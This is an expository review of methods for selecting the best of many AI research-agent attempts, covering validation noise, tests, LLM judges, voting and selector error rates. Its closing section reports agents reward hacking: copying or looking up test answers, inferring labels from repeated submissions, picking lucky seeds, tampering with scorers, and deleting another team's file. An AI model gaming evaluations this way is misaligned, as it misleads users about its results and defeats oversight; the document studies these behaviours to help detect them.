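In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance agents lose by choosing programs with their own scores. They used MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 MLE-bench competitions. The agents ran on DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, both now old models, and had 24 hours per competition. Each agent wrote many programs, scored them by cross-validation (training several times, each time holding out a different part of the training data), and submitted the highest-scoring one. The researchers repeated this 20 times per competition with R1 and 10 with o3. The best agent won a medal in 47.7% of its attempts.

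The agents appeared to improve for longer than they really did. With AIDE, an earlier agent that the researchers used for comparison, the medal rate implied by the validation scores kept rising throughout the 24 hours, while the true rate levelled off and then declined slightly. In 90-hour runs, the validation scores of the researchers' own agents also kept rising, but one agent's true medal rate reached about 53% and then fell, and another's began to fall after about 50 hours.

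Toledo and colleagues then repeated the final choice using the true test scores, without changing the programs. This oracle selection raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points according to the paper's summary, or 9 to 11.6 according to its detailed results. The agents had therefore written better programs than the ones they submitted. The researchers also let agents use test scores throughout the search. For agents with the two more elaborate search methods, this helped no more than using the scores only for the final choice. For the simpler, greedy agents, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the gain from using test scores throughout.

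Counting the best of the three programs with the highest validation scores added about 10 points, so validation scores were good enough to produce a short list but not to pick the winner from it. This helps most when the task allows several submissions. Otherwise, the user still has to choose among the three, but can check each one much more thoroughly than if there were a hundred.

These were choices among programs from a single attempt. Choosing among separate attempts can be harder because each agent may have built its own validation procedure. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found this problem with the more recent model GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-bench competitions. The model first made fresh attempts of up to six hours each until 24 hours had passed, and the researchers kept the attempt with the best self-reported score. The result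 was 6.8 percentile points worse than with oracle selection. When the model instead worked in one 24-hour session, the gap was 1.9 points. The researchers suggest that the long session kept using the same validation code, which made its scores more comparable.

They also ran three such sessions in parallel on 14 competitions:

| Arrangement | Percentile, chosen by the agents' own scores | Percentile, oracle selection |
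|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| Three independent sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 |

The two extra sessions raised the best available result by 2.5 points and the chosen result by 1.3. Both differences are within the margin of error, and the sessions shared one machine, which may have slowed them down. Still, one would expect the chosen result to improve less if the three agents' scores weren't comparable. Scoring all three submissions again with the same code on the same hidden examples would make the scores comparable with little extra work.

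The problem persists with newer models. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had the highest validation score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but scored 13.5% on the test set, compared with 22.4% for Kimi K3. On problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.2% in validation but 50.8% on the 2026 test, where GLM-5.2 scored 63.3%. One year of AIME has only 30 problems, so luck may explain much of the second example.

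### Hidden, consistent evaluation in AIRA2

Eight months after Toledo and colleagues published their results, an overlapping team at Meta tested a remedy in AIRA2, the system in which eight agents improve each other's solutions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues randomly divided each competition's labelled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for selection, and used this split in every run. They used the competition's own test set for the final test. The agents never saw the search or selection labels. A separate program ran and scored each solution, and returned only the search score. When time ran out, the system submitted the solution with the best selection score.

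The researchers compared this with a version in which the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores:

| Evaluation | Percentile after 24 hours | Percentile after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden and consistent | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| By the agents themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The differences here come from the paper's results table. The paper's text lists them as 13.0 and 18.4 points, without explaining the discrepancy. Either way, the gains are much larger than the standard errors of about 4 points. The agents with hidden evaluation also had 20% less training data, so better scoring more than made up for the loss.

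The 48 extra hours improved the results only with hidden evaluation. Toledo and colleagues had attributed such stagnation to overfitting, in which a program fits the particular validation examples instead of the general pattern. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing the final solution by its score on the search set, which had guided the agents for 72 hours. If the solutions had overfitted those examples, this method should have given clearly worse results than choosing by score on the untouched selection set, and the results should have declined over time. But the two methods worked almost equally well, and test performance kept rising with both.

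The researchers conclude that noise in the evaluation caused the earlier decline. When each program has its own validation split and scoring code, some score high because of an easy split or a bug. The system keeps one of these as its best so far and builds on it, and a longer search has more chances to find another. With a fixed split and shared scoring code, an easy set of examples helps every program equally.

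The comparison changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the fixed split, the hidden labels or the external scoring. It suggests that the separate selection set contributed little. A user who is short of data could therefore choose the attempt with the best score on the search set and still keep most of the benefit, as long as the labels stay hidden and the same code scores every attempt. Testing the chosen attempt on fresh data would then be even more important, because the agents would have tuned their attempts to the same score used to choose among them.

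The gap to oracle selection was still about 4 percentile points after 24 hours, and slightly smaller after 72. No selector that relies on a limited number of examples can close it completely. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem when agents get more computing time.

### How often agents can reuse a validation set

An agent learns a little about the particular examples in the search set from each score it receives. In principle, an agent that submits enough versions can fit those examples without learning anything useful. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested how much this happens. They gave agents running Claude Opus eight tasks, from predicting incomes in census data to training image classifiers and small language models. An agent could change its training code and request a validation score up to several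 hundred times, but couldn't see the validation examples. The researchers measured true performance on a separate hold-out set. Validation and hold-out scores stayed close to each other on all eight tasks.

Their explanation is that successful strategies are short. A strategy that fits in a few words can't contain much information about thousands of individual examples. To test this, they had another agent compress the strategy behind each new best score into at most 32 tokens, roughly a line of text. A fresh agent then had to build the model from that line and the training data alone. In 38 of 41 cases, the new model's validation score was no more than 5% worse than the original's. Without any description, fresh agents only matched the first agent's starting result, so the improvement came from the information in those lines.

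The researchers also reduced the feedback to a single bit. After each submission, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best. Agents did as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. A user can adopt this at no cost, and it allows a mathematical guarantee. With 95% confidence, the validation score at every improvement is within this margin of the true value:

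**margin = √[ln(2S/δ) / (2 × number of examples)]**

S is the number of different feedback sequences that could have led to that improvement, and δ is the accepted chance of error, here 5% divided by the maximum number of improvements. With 5,000 examples, at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. Guaranteeing a margin of 1 point at the seventh improvement would take about 110,000 examples. The formula covers the worst case, so it overstates the usual error. A tighter version of the formula for accuracy scores gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, where the measured gaps were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

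The result was different when agents could open the validation files and were told to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, validation scores were more than 10% better than hold-out scores because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents given a description of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of those 38 scores. They also failed in 6 of the other 64 cases, so this check can raise a false alarm. Some of these tests used very small or partly mislabelled validation sets to make overfitting easier, and the 38 cases don't indicate how often agents would overfit in ordinary use.

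The reassuring results came from validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples (5 million tokens for the language-modelling task), and most users have fewer. Hu and Tang studied much smaller sets. They had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks, keeping a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed set of examples. With 16 examples, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out examples. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most rewrites after the first were harmful, so a rewrite kept because of a lucky score was often worse than the version it replaced.

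Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, such as requiring it to win again on the other half of the examples. None reliably improved the final results over accepting every apparent improvement. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 examples not used in the selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. A user with only a few hundred labelled examples therefore has to accept either an unreliable choice or an imprecise estimate of the result. Labelling another thousand examples may help more than running another eight attempts.

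## Choosing a winner with tests, judges or votes

Much research work has no held-out score for ranking attempts. A software repair either fixes the bug or doesn't, and one false sentence can ruin a written report. In these cases, a user can run tests, ask a language model to judge the attempts, or look for an answer that several attempts share. All of these methods make mistakes, and the most harmful is usually accepting a failed attempt.

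### What an imperfect selector can achieve

Suppose the selector accepts or rejects each attempt, and the user keeps one of the accepted attempts at random. The chance that the kept attempt is successful depends on the per-attempt success rate p, the share t of successful attempts that the selector accepts, and the false acceptance rate f, which is the share of failed attempts that it accepts.

An attempt is both successful and accepted with probability a = tp. The selector also accepts some failures, so the chance that it accepts an attempt at all is s = a + f(1 − p). Among accepted attempts, the share of successes is therefore a/s. The chance that the selector accepts at least one of n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n, by the same reasoning as for coverage. Iyengar proves that selected success is the product of the two:

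**selected success = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^n]**

This holds because each accepted attempt has the same chance, a/s, of being a success, however many others the selector has accepted. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A batch counts as a failure if the selector rejects every attempt in it.

With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a is 0.18, s is 0.26 and a/s is 69%:

| Attempts | Coverage | Selected success |
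|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 8 | 83% | 63% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 69% |

Selected success can't exceed a/s, the *precision ceiling*, however many attempts the user makes. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) expresses this kind of loss as an *equivalent budget*, the smallest number of candidates from which an oracle would do as well as the real selector. An oracle choosing from six attempts succeeds 74% of the time here, which is more often than this selector succeeds with a thousand.

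The ceiling is lower on harder tasks because they produce more failures for the selector to accept by mistake. With the same t and f, the ceiling is 90% at p = 0.5 but only 32% at p = 0.05. Reducing false acceptances raises the ceiling most. At p = 0.2, halving f to 0.05 raises it from 69% to 82%, while increasing t from 0.9 to 1 raises it only to 71%. Reaching 90% with t still at 0.9 would require f = 0.025.

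### Filtering, stopping early and taking the top score

Filtering a single attempt lowers the chance of success. In the example it falls from 20% to 18%, because the selector rejects a tenth of the good attempts and has no others to replace them. Iyengar measured a larger loss on recorded attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Keeping only the repairs that a language model had estimated were more than 50% likely to be correct cut the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%.

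Strict filtering is worthwhile once there are other attempts to fall back on. Iyengar's planning method, which sets the threshold using a labelled pilot, used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. A user who prefers no result to a wrong one might still filter a single attempt. In the example, filtering raises the share of submitted results that are correct from 20% to 69%.

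A user with an accept-or-reject selector can reasonably stop at the first accepted attempt, since a later accepted attempt would have the same chance of being right. In the example, a user who allows up to 16 attempts would need 3.8 on average. Iyengar simulated this rule on programming-contest problems, using measured success and acceptance rates. It saved 5–25% of the attempts with almost no loss of success. The savings were modest because the models never solved most of the problems, so the tests rarely accepted anything. Using the saved attempts on unsolved problems raised success by 0.56 percentage points.

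If the selector gives scores, the user can instead keep the attempt with the highest score. This always produces a result. Its maximum success rate is the share of top-scoring attempts that succeed, which can be higher or lower than the share among all attempts above a threshold.

For example, suppose the selector from the table scores each accepted attempt medium or high, and two thirds of the accepted successes score high. If only a fifth of the accepted failures score high, picking the top-scoring attempt has a ceiling of 88%, compared with 69% for picking an accepted attempt at random. If all the accepted failures score high, perhaps because they exploit a weakness in the check, the ceiling is 60%.

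Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many judges worked better than accept-or-reject judging on some tasks and worse on others. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, taking the top score gave 86–93% success, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judging. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it gave only about 43%, while a single accept-or-reject judgement per answer gave 46–49%. On the software repairs, taking the top score beat every fixed threshold with two or more attempts.

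### Tests

A test runs the submitted work and checks what it does, such as whether a function returns the right output or a simulation conserves energy. Tests take little compute and are repeatable, and a persuasive write-up doesn't affect them. If a test covers everything that matters, you need no other selector. Sunkaraneni and colleagues recovered nearly all of the gain available from repeated attempts at Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, by using a program to check the solutions.

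Most tests cover only some of what matters, so wrong programs can pass. Iyengar compared the original HumanEval tests with a larger set written later for the same problems. Of the programs that failed the larger set, the original tests passed 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, those with higher success rates generally had more of their wrong programs accepted by the original tests (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is probably because stronger models avoid obvious errors, and their remaining errors show up only in unusual cases.

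A strong model's higher success rate can make up for this. With p = 0.9, t = 1 and f = 0.31, the precision ceiling is 97%. But if the same model's p is only 0.2 on a harder task, with f unchanged, the ceiling is 45%.

A model can also write the tests. If it misunderstands the task, its tests may accept solutions that share the misunderstanding, especially when the same attempt produces both the tests and the solution. It is safer to write the tests from the task description before the attempts start and to use the same tests for every attempt. Before using the tests, the user can try them on one solution known to be right and one known to be wrong.

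### Judging attempts one at a time or in pairs

A language-model judge reads an attempt and returns a score or a verdict. It can assess things that are hard to test, such as whether a conclusion follows from the data. But its scores are often too coarse to choose between attempts at the same task.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference ratings, but picking the top-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, because some prompts had better answers than others and the judge scored those answers higher. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

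The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied. Landesberg gives an example of four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If they all get the same score, the user has to pick at random, and the chosen answer's quality averages 0.74.

Asking the judge which of two answers is better avoids most ties. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which inflates these figures. The benefit was less consistent when the judge chose among four answers.

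Sunkaraneni and colleagues combined both kinds of judging in the software-repair experiment that raised success from 67.0% to 76.4%. Judges first rejected repairs that looked faulty. They then compared every remaining pair, up to 28 pairs for eight attempts, and the system kept the repair that won the most comparisons. The researchers measure such a selector by its *recovery*:

**recovery = (selected success − single-attempt success) / (coverage − single-attempt success)**

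The ratio here is (76.4 − 67.0)/(79.0 − 67.0), or 78%. Most of the gain from 67.0% to 76.4% was cheap. One vote per pair gave a selected success rate of 75.5% at a total cost of $0.97 per task, and three votes gave 76.2% at $1.10.

Repeating a comparison helps if the judge's errors are independent. If a judge picks the better attempt 60% of the time, taking the majority of nine independent votes would raise that to 73%. If the judge misreads the same detail every time, more votes won't correct the error, but more information helps. When judges could read the code repository, their accuracy on pairs where only one repair was correct rose from 54% to 59% (counting ties as half right), and recovery rose from 24% to 40%. In other experiments by the same team, a simple rule beat a weak judge, and one judge did worse than no selection.

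Research reports are particularly hard to judge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) took the reports and working records of research agents and had a language model insert one error into each. Two human annotators checked the altered versions. Fourteen judge models then scored the original and the altered version separately, and a judge was right only if it gave the original a higher score. The highest accuracy was 46% for errors in reasoning, 55% for errors in tool use and 48% for errors in the final report.

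Ties counted as wrong, so a score below 50% doesn't mean the judge preferred the faulty version. Two real attempts also tend to differ by more than one small edit. But one such error can invalidate a result, and the judges usually didn't penalize it. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better.

Judges need the right evidence. In an experiment in *AgentHorizon* (2026), a judge saw full records of agents using computers, but not the users' requests. It classified 98.9% of the records as successful, even when they belonged to a different request. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that read a fixed record from those that gather further evidence themselves. The second kind could rerun an attempt's code instead of trusting the reported result.

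*BabelJudge* (2026) notes that judges may also favour the longer record or the one they see first, and may overlook tool calls that have the wrong inputs or name tools that don't exist. Showing the judge every pair in both orders, and counting the pair as a tie if the verdict changes, removes the effect of position. The other weaknesses need automatic checks, such as comparing each tool call with the list of available tools.

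### Panels of judges and trained scorers

Adding judges helps only when their mistakes differ. Iyengar analysed verdicts by eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, but the share of selected answers that were correct barely changed.

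On GPQA, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. The success rate of the selected answers rose by 1.2 points with 4 attempts and by 4.8 points with 64. In general, extra votes raise the precision ceiling only if they reduce the ratio of false to true acceptances (f/t).

*Reward models*, an alternative to prompted judges, learn from examples of better and worse answers to output a single number. They take little compute to run and give finer scores, but can learn to reward irrelevant features such as length. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 judges and reward models on mathematics and reasoning questions. Giving the more accurate ones more weight improved success by up to 11.2 points over a plain average. Those weights came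 from labels for every answer, and with labels for only 1% of the questions, accuracy fell by about 20% on average.

Their system, Weaver, therefore estimates each judge's accuracy mostly from how often the judges agree. It assumes that judges make unrelated mistakes, so two accurate judges should agree more often than two poor ones. This assumption is doubtful for language models. Bay and Yearick cite measurements on nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. By their formula for the effective number of samples, nine such judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

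### Agreement among attempts

If attempts end in a short answer, such as a number, the user can keep the most common answer. This needs no judge, and it works well when correct attempts agree and wrong ones differ. Suppose an agent gives the right answer 30% of the time and gives any one wrong answer at most 10% of the time. With enough attempts, the right answer wins the vote almost every time, even though most attempts are wrong.

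If the agent instead gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, that answer wins the vote. By the law of large numbers, as attempts increase, the share giving each answer approaches that answer's probability, so the vote settles on the agent's most likely answer. On this question, more attempts raise coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is correct) towards 100%, while the chance that the vote picks the correct answer falls towards zero.

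Bay and Yearick measured both effects on MATH-500 with 256 answers per problem from a small Llama model. A single answer was right about 27% of the time, the most common answer was right on 45% of problems, and coverage reached 88%. The vote had almost stopped improving after about 64 answers, so the remaining 192 added correct answers that the vote didn't pick. More than half the answers were right on only 20% of problems, so the vote did succeed on many problems that the model usually got wrong.

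Voting rarely suits open-ended research, because no two programs or reports are the same. The user could reduce each attempt to a comparable answer, such as whether a treatment worked, and take the most common one. Agreement is better evidence when the attempts used different data and methods. But the vote doesn't show which program or report best supports the answer, and it discards any discovery that only one attempt made.

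### Choosing which experiments to run

Research agents also have to choose among ideas they haven't tried yet, because they can write programs much faster than they can run them. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to do this in the research agent that Toledo and colleagues had used. At each step, the agent writes 15 candidate programs. A language model without special training compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, with earlier programs and their scores as context, and the agent runs only the winner.

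The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one processor per run. A score of 0 is the worst result any agent had produced, and 1 is the best published result. The same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and compared the programs:

| How the agent chose among 15 programs | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Model compares plans and code | 0.711 |
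| Model also runs small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Oracle, best validation score | 0.748 |
| Oracle, best test score | 0.759 |

The oracles ran all 15 programs at every step, but only the chosen program's running time counted against the 24 hours. Comparing code achieved 36% of the test-score oracle's improvement, and pilot experiments raised this to 60%. Both selectors reached the random agent's final score after about 15 hours. The evidence is fairly thin, though. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either selector beat a run without one 59% of the time, and the lower bounds of the confidence intervals are just above 50%.

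In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of earlier programs, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each identified the more promising program 65–67% of the time. When a model read all three explanations and then decided, it was right 69% of the time. Pilot experiments improved accuracy more, to 79% with five minutes of experiments and 84% with four hours. Pilots on the full data were more reliable than those on a sample.

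These gains came from choices made within an attempt. When Foster and colleagues used the selector to choose the final program, it did not do significantly better than choosing by hidden validation scores. The selector is therefore most useful when running every candidate would take too many resources.

Choosing research ideas before any results exist may be harder. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose and rank follow-up experiments. A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results. The proposers' first choices matched the most valued experiment more often than random picks would, but the study didn't show that they beat taking the first experiment on the list.

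### Checks that an agent writes for itself

Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, had the agent's own model, GPT-5.5, design the selector. The tasks involved customer service and everyday apps rather than research, but as in research, the agent had no answer key. The model read the rules and tool descriptions and wrote one to three judges, such as one that checks for unwanted side effects. The system then froze the judges so the agent couldn't loosen them later.

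After each attempt, the judges examine both the state of the system, such as the bookings in an airline database, and the agent's account of its work. If the attempt fails, the agent gets feedback and tries once more. The second attempt replaces the first only if it passes or scores higher by a clear margin.

Over five repeats of 50 tasks, this system scored 6.0 points higher than the plain agent, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 12.3. In a second set of experiments the gain was 7.8 points, and removing the second attempt lowered the score by the same amount. The system also kept notes from earlier tasks, so the comparison with the plain agent doesn't measure selection alone.

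The judges were very strict, passing 6% to 64% of tasks in four areas where the true success rates were 66% to 90%. This did little harm, because rejecting a good attempt usually only led to an unnecessary retry. On telecom tasks, success rose from 70.2% after the first attempt to 76.3% after selection, while on one set of app tasks it fell from 90.5% to 89.9%. An oracle that always picked the better of the two attempts would have added 2.4 to 12 points to the final results.

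Asgari and colleagues then used ten labelled tasks per area to decide which judges to keep and how strict to make them. This added 2.0 points. With the adjusted judges, results were still 0.3 to 4.6 points below an oracle's.

### A physical check and a judge for crystal structures

The crystal-structure problems in pXRD-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, allow a comparison between a physical check and a language-model judge. Software can calculate the diffraction pattern that a proposed structure would produce and measure how far it is from the data. For 18 of the 20 problems, at least one of eight attempts found a correct structure. Choosing the structure with the best fit gave a correct one for all 18, matching an oracle.

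The fit worked less well for accepting or rejecting a single attempt, because some wrong structures fit better than many correct ones. The researchers therefore had a language-model judge review the fit, the structure and the agent's working record. They tuned its instructions on labelled examples and tested it on 200 attempts, of which 141 had found a correct structure:

| Selector | Wrong attempts accepted | Correct attempts rejected | Correct share of accepted attempts |
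|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with first instructions | 1 of 59 | 73 of 141 | 98.6% |
| Judge with tuned instructions | 7 of 59 | 38 of 141 | 93.6% |
| Cutoff on the fit alone | 7 of 59 | 44 of 141 | 93.3% |

Tuning made the judge more accurate overall, but mostly by making it more lenient. The original instructions are better if a wrong structure would waste months of laboratory work, and the tuned ones are better if the main concern is limiting extra attempts. The researchers chose the cutoff afterwards to match the tuned judge's false acceptances, so a cutoff fixed in advance might do worse.

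They also used the judge to decide which of the 20 problems needed another attempt. The first attempts solved 13. A second round, in which the agent saw the judge's reasons, raised the total to 17. A third round of fresh attempts raised it to 18, and a fourth added nothing. The first three rounds solved as many problems as were solved at least once in eight full rounds, at less than half the cost. The problems were simulated, with no impurities, and real samples may have several structures that fit almost equally well.

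### Measuring a selector's errors

To estimate t and f, a user needs finished attempts whose outcomes have been determined by experts or by a slow but reliable test. The selector judges these attempts without seeing those outcomes. If it accepts 18 of 20 successes and 2 of 20 failures, the estimates are t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The formula also needs p, which has to be estimated from the agent's normal attempts, because a sample chosen to have equal numbers of successes and failures doesn't show how often the agent succeeds.

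Twenty failures give only a rough estimate of f. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so at p = 0.2 and t = 0.9, the precision ceiling could be anywhere from 42% to 95%. Showing that f is below 5% takes about 60 failures, even if the selector rejects them all. Archived failures from similar tasks can add to the sample. To reduce labeling work, the user can label only accepted attempts, which measures a/s directly but doesn't show how many good attempts the selector rejects.

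The pilot should cover several tasks, with several attempts at each. Iyengar found that judges were more lenient on easier tasks. On GPQA with 64 attempts, the gain from extra votes was 4.8 points. A forecast that used the judges' average error rates predicted 10.0, while one that kept each task's results together predicted 4.6. For selectors that score or compare attempts, Landesberg recommends reporting the correlation within each task, the share of ties, how often the selector picks the best attempt, and how much of the possible improvement it achieves.

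A user who adjusts the selector needs separate labelled tasks to test the change. Asgari and colleagues used six of their ten labelled tasks to find a better combination of judges and the other four to check it, which is enough to catch a large mistake but not a small one. They adopted a new combination only if it matched the labels more often and increased neither type of error. In the main experiment, only one of five proposed selectors met this standard, so the system kept the original judges in the other four areas.

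The user has to repeat these measurements whenever the agent changes, because a new model changes p and the kinds of mistakes that reach the selector. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a small and a large Llama model using 19 reward models with fixed thresholds. For 16 reward models, more of the large model's wrong answers passed than the small model's. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, this was true for only 9. Tests that only pass or fail have no threshold to adjust, so a stronger agent may need harder tests.

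## Checking that the winning result is real

The highest-scoring attempt may have won through cheating or a bug. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. For example, an agent that copies the test answers into its program gets a perfect score, which no honest attempt can beat. The more attempts a user makes, the more likely one of them has a falsely high score, so the winner needs closer inspection than an ordinary attempt.

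### How selection favours cheating

Suppose each attempt cheats with probability h, and a cheat always scores higher than honest work. One cheating attempt among n is then enough to win. If attempts are independent, the coverage formula gives the chance of this, with cheating in place of success:

**chance that a cheating attempt wins = 1 − (1 − h)^n**

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, provides realistic values for h. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. With 16 attempts, a rate of 4.1% gives a 49% chance of at least one cheating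 attempt, and a rate of 0.8% gives a 12% chance.

The table adds an assumption that 30% of attempts succeed honestly, and that the user keeps one of these whenever no attempt has cheated:

| Attempts | At least one cheat (h = 0.8%) | User keeps an honest success (h = 0.8%) | At least one cheat (h = 4.1%) | User keeps an honest success (h = 4.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 30% | 4.1% | 30% |
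| 4 | 3% | 74% | 15% | 66% |
| 8 | 6% | 89% | 28% | 68% |
| 16 | 12% | 88% | 49% | 51% |
| 32 | 23% | 77% | 74% | 26% |

At 4.1%, the best number of attempts is six, which gives a 70% chance of keeping an honest success. With 32 attempts, the user does worse than with one.

The rates are averages across scenarios, so the risk on a given task can be very different. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%. It would cheat on even a single attempt at a task like that one scenario, but 32 attempts at a task like the others would be safe.

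Cheating doesn't always raise the score. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists what Gray Swan counts as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Best-of-n selection might not pick an attempt like that.

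The formula also fails for agents that see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too, although they rarely did so when working alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. One cheat can therefore spoil most of the results in a team with a shared record.

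### Cheats, bugs and lucky seeds in research tasks

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents had to train a strong model using a weaker model's judgements. They found several ways to score well without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was often correct. On a set of programming questions, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were right more often. Neither trick needs the weak model's judgements, so neither shows how to supervise a stronger model.

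The agents also picked lucky random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, and changing it changes the score a little. In one extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the best one, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

Wen and colleagues removed all labels from the agents' workspaces and scored predictions on a separate server. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, and some used the returned scores to work out the labels of individual test examples. Capping submissions stopped these hacks only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared.

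Cutting submissions from 100 to ten removes only about 40% of the gain from lucky seeds, because the best of 100 seeds is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of ten is 1.5. Exploiting a shortcut in the data can raise the score with a single submission. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

A bug can have the same effect without any attempt to cheat. In the AIRA2 case described earlier, a program got a perfect validation score no matter what it predicted.

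AIRA2's own scoring hid the labels from the agents, but this didn't help when the answers were available elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning research tasks, the system beat the best published result on 11. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read all the solution code by hand and found only six of the 11 wins to be clean. On a task about financial questions, an agent had downloaded the original dataset, including the test answers, and built a lookup table. The table scored 1.0, compared with 0.78 for the published method. On a task about what a pronoun refers to, all three winning runs had trained on data that served as the test set.

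The other three cases are less clear-cut. The agents had chosen ready-made models that were already specialised for a closely related task, or whose original training had probably included similar problems. That is a good solution for someone who just needs a working model, but it isn't evidence of a better method.

Cheating can be more common than success. Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026), in *DeltaML-Bench*, gave agents 48 published machine-learning projects and asked them to improve on each paper's result. Each agent made four 6-hour runs or two 12-hour runs per task:

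| Model with a standard agent program | Runs flagged for gaming | Runs that improved on the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 6 hours | 33.3% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 12 hours | 47.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5, 6 hours | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, 12 hours | 9.4% | 15.6% |

The audit flagged all four of Claude's 6-hour runs on the benchmark's one language task, which is about summarising news articles. When the same models used a program that searches through a tree of solutions, the audit flagged no runs. The researchers don't know which part of the program made the difference, and they haven't measured how often their audit misses cheating or flags honest work. Both models date from 2025, and Gray Swan's figures suggest that the leading models now cheat less.

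Moukpe and colleagues also recall that agents working on METR's RE-Bench tasks had changed the files containing the correct answers and manipulated numerical precision.

Excluding such runs can change a result a lot. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average. Counting only passes without cheating reduced this to 26.1%, and some models' scores had been up to five times too high. Strict instructions cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. It is therefore worth telling an agent not to cheat, but the winning run still needs checking.

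A best score that climbs steadily can come from better ideas, but it can also come from resubmitting the same work to a noisy judge until it gets a lucky result. It's rarely possible to tell which happened from the scores alone. Even with hundreds of submissions to look through, it's better to check what the agent did between two improvements, and whether the task's measure captures what the user wanted, than to ask a language model to confirm the impression people get from the scores.

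### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
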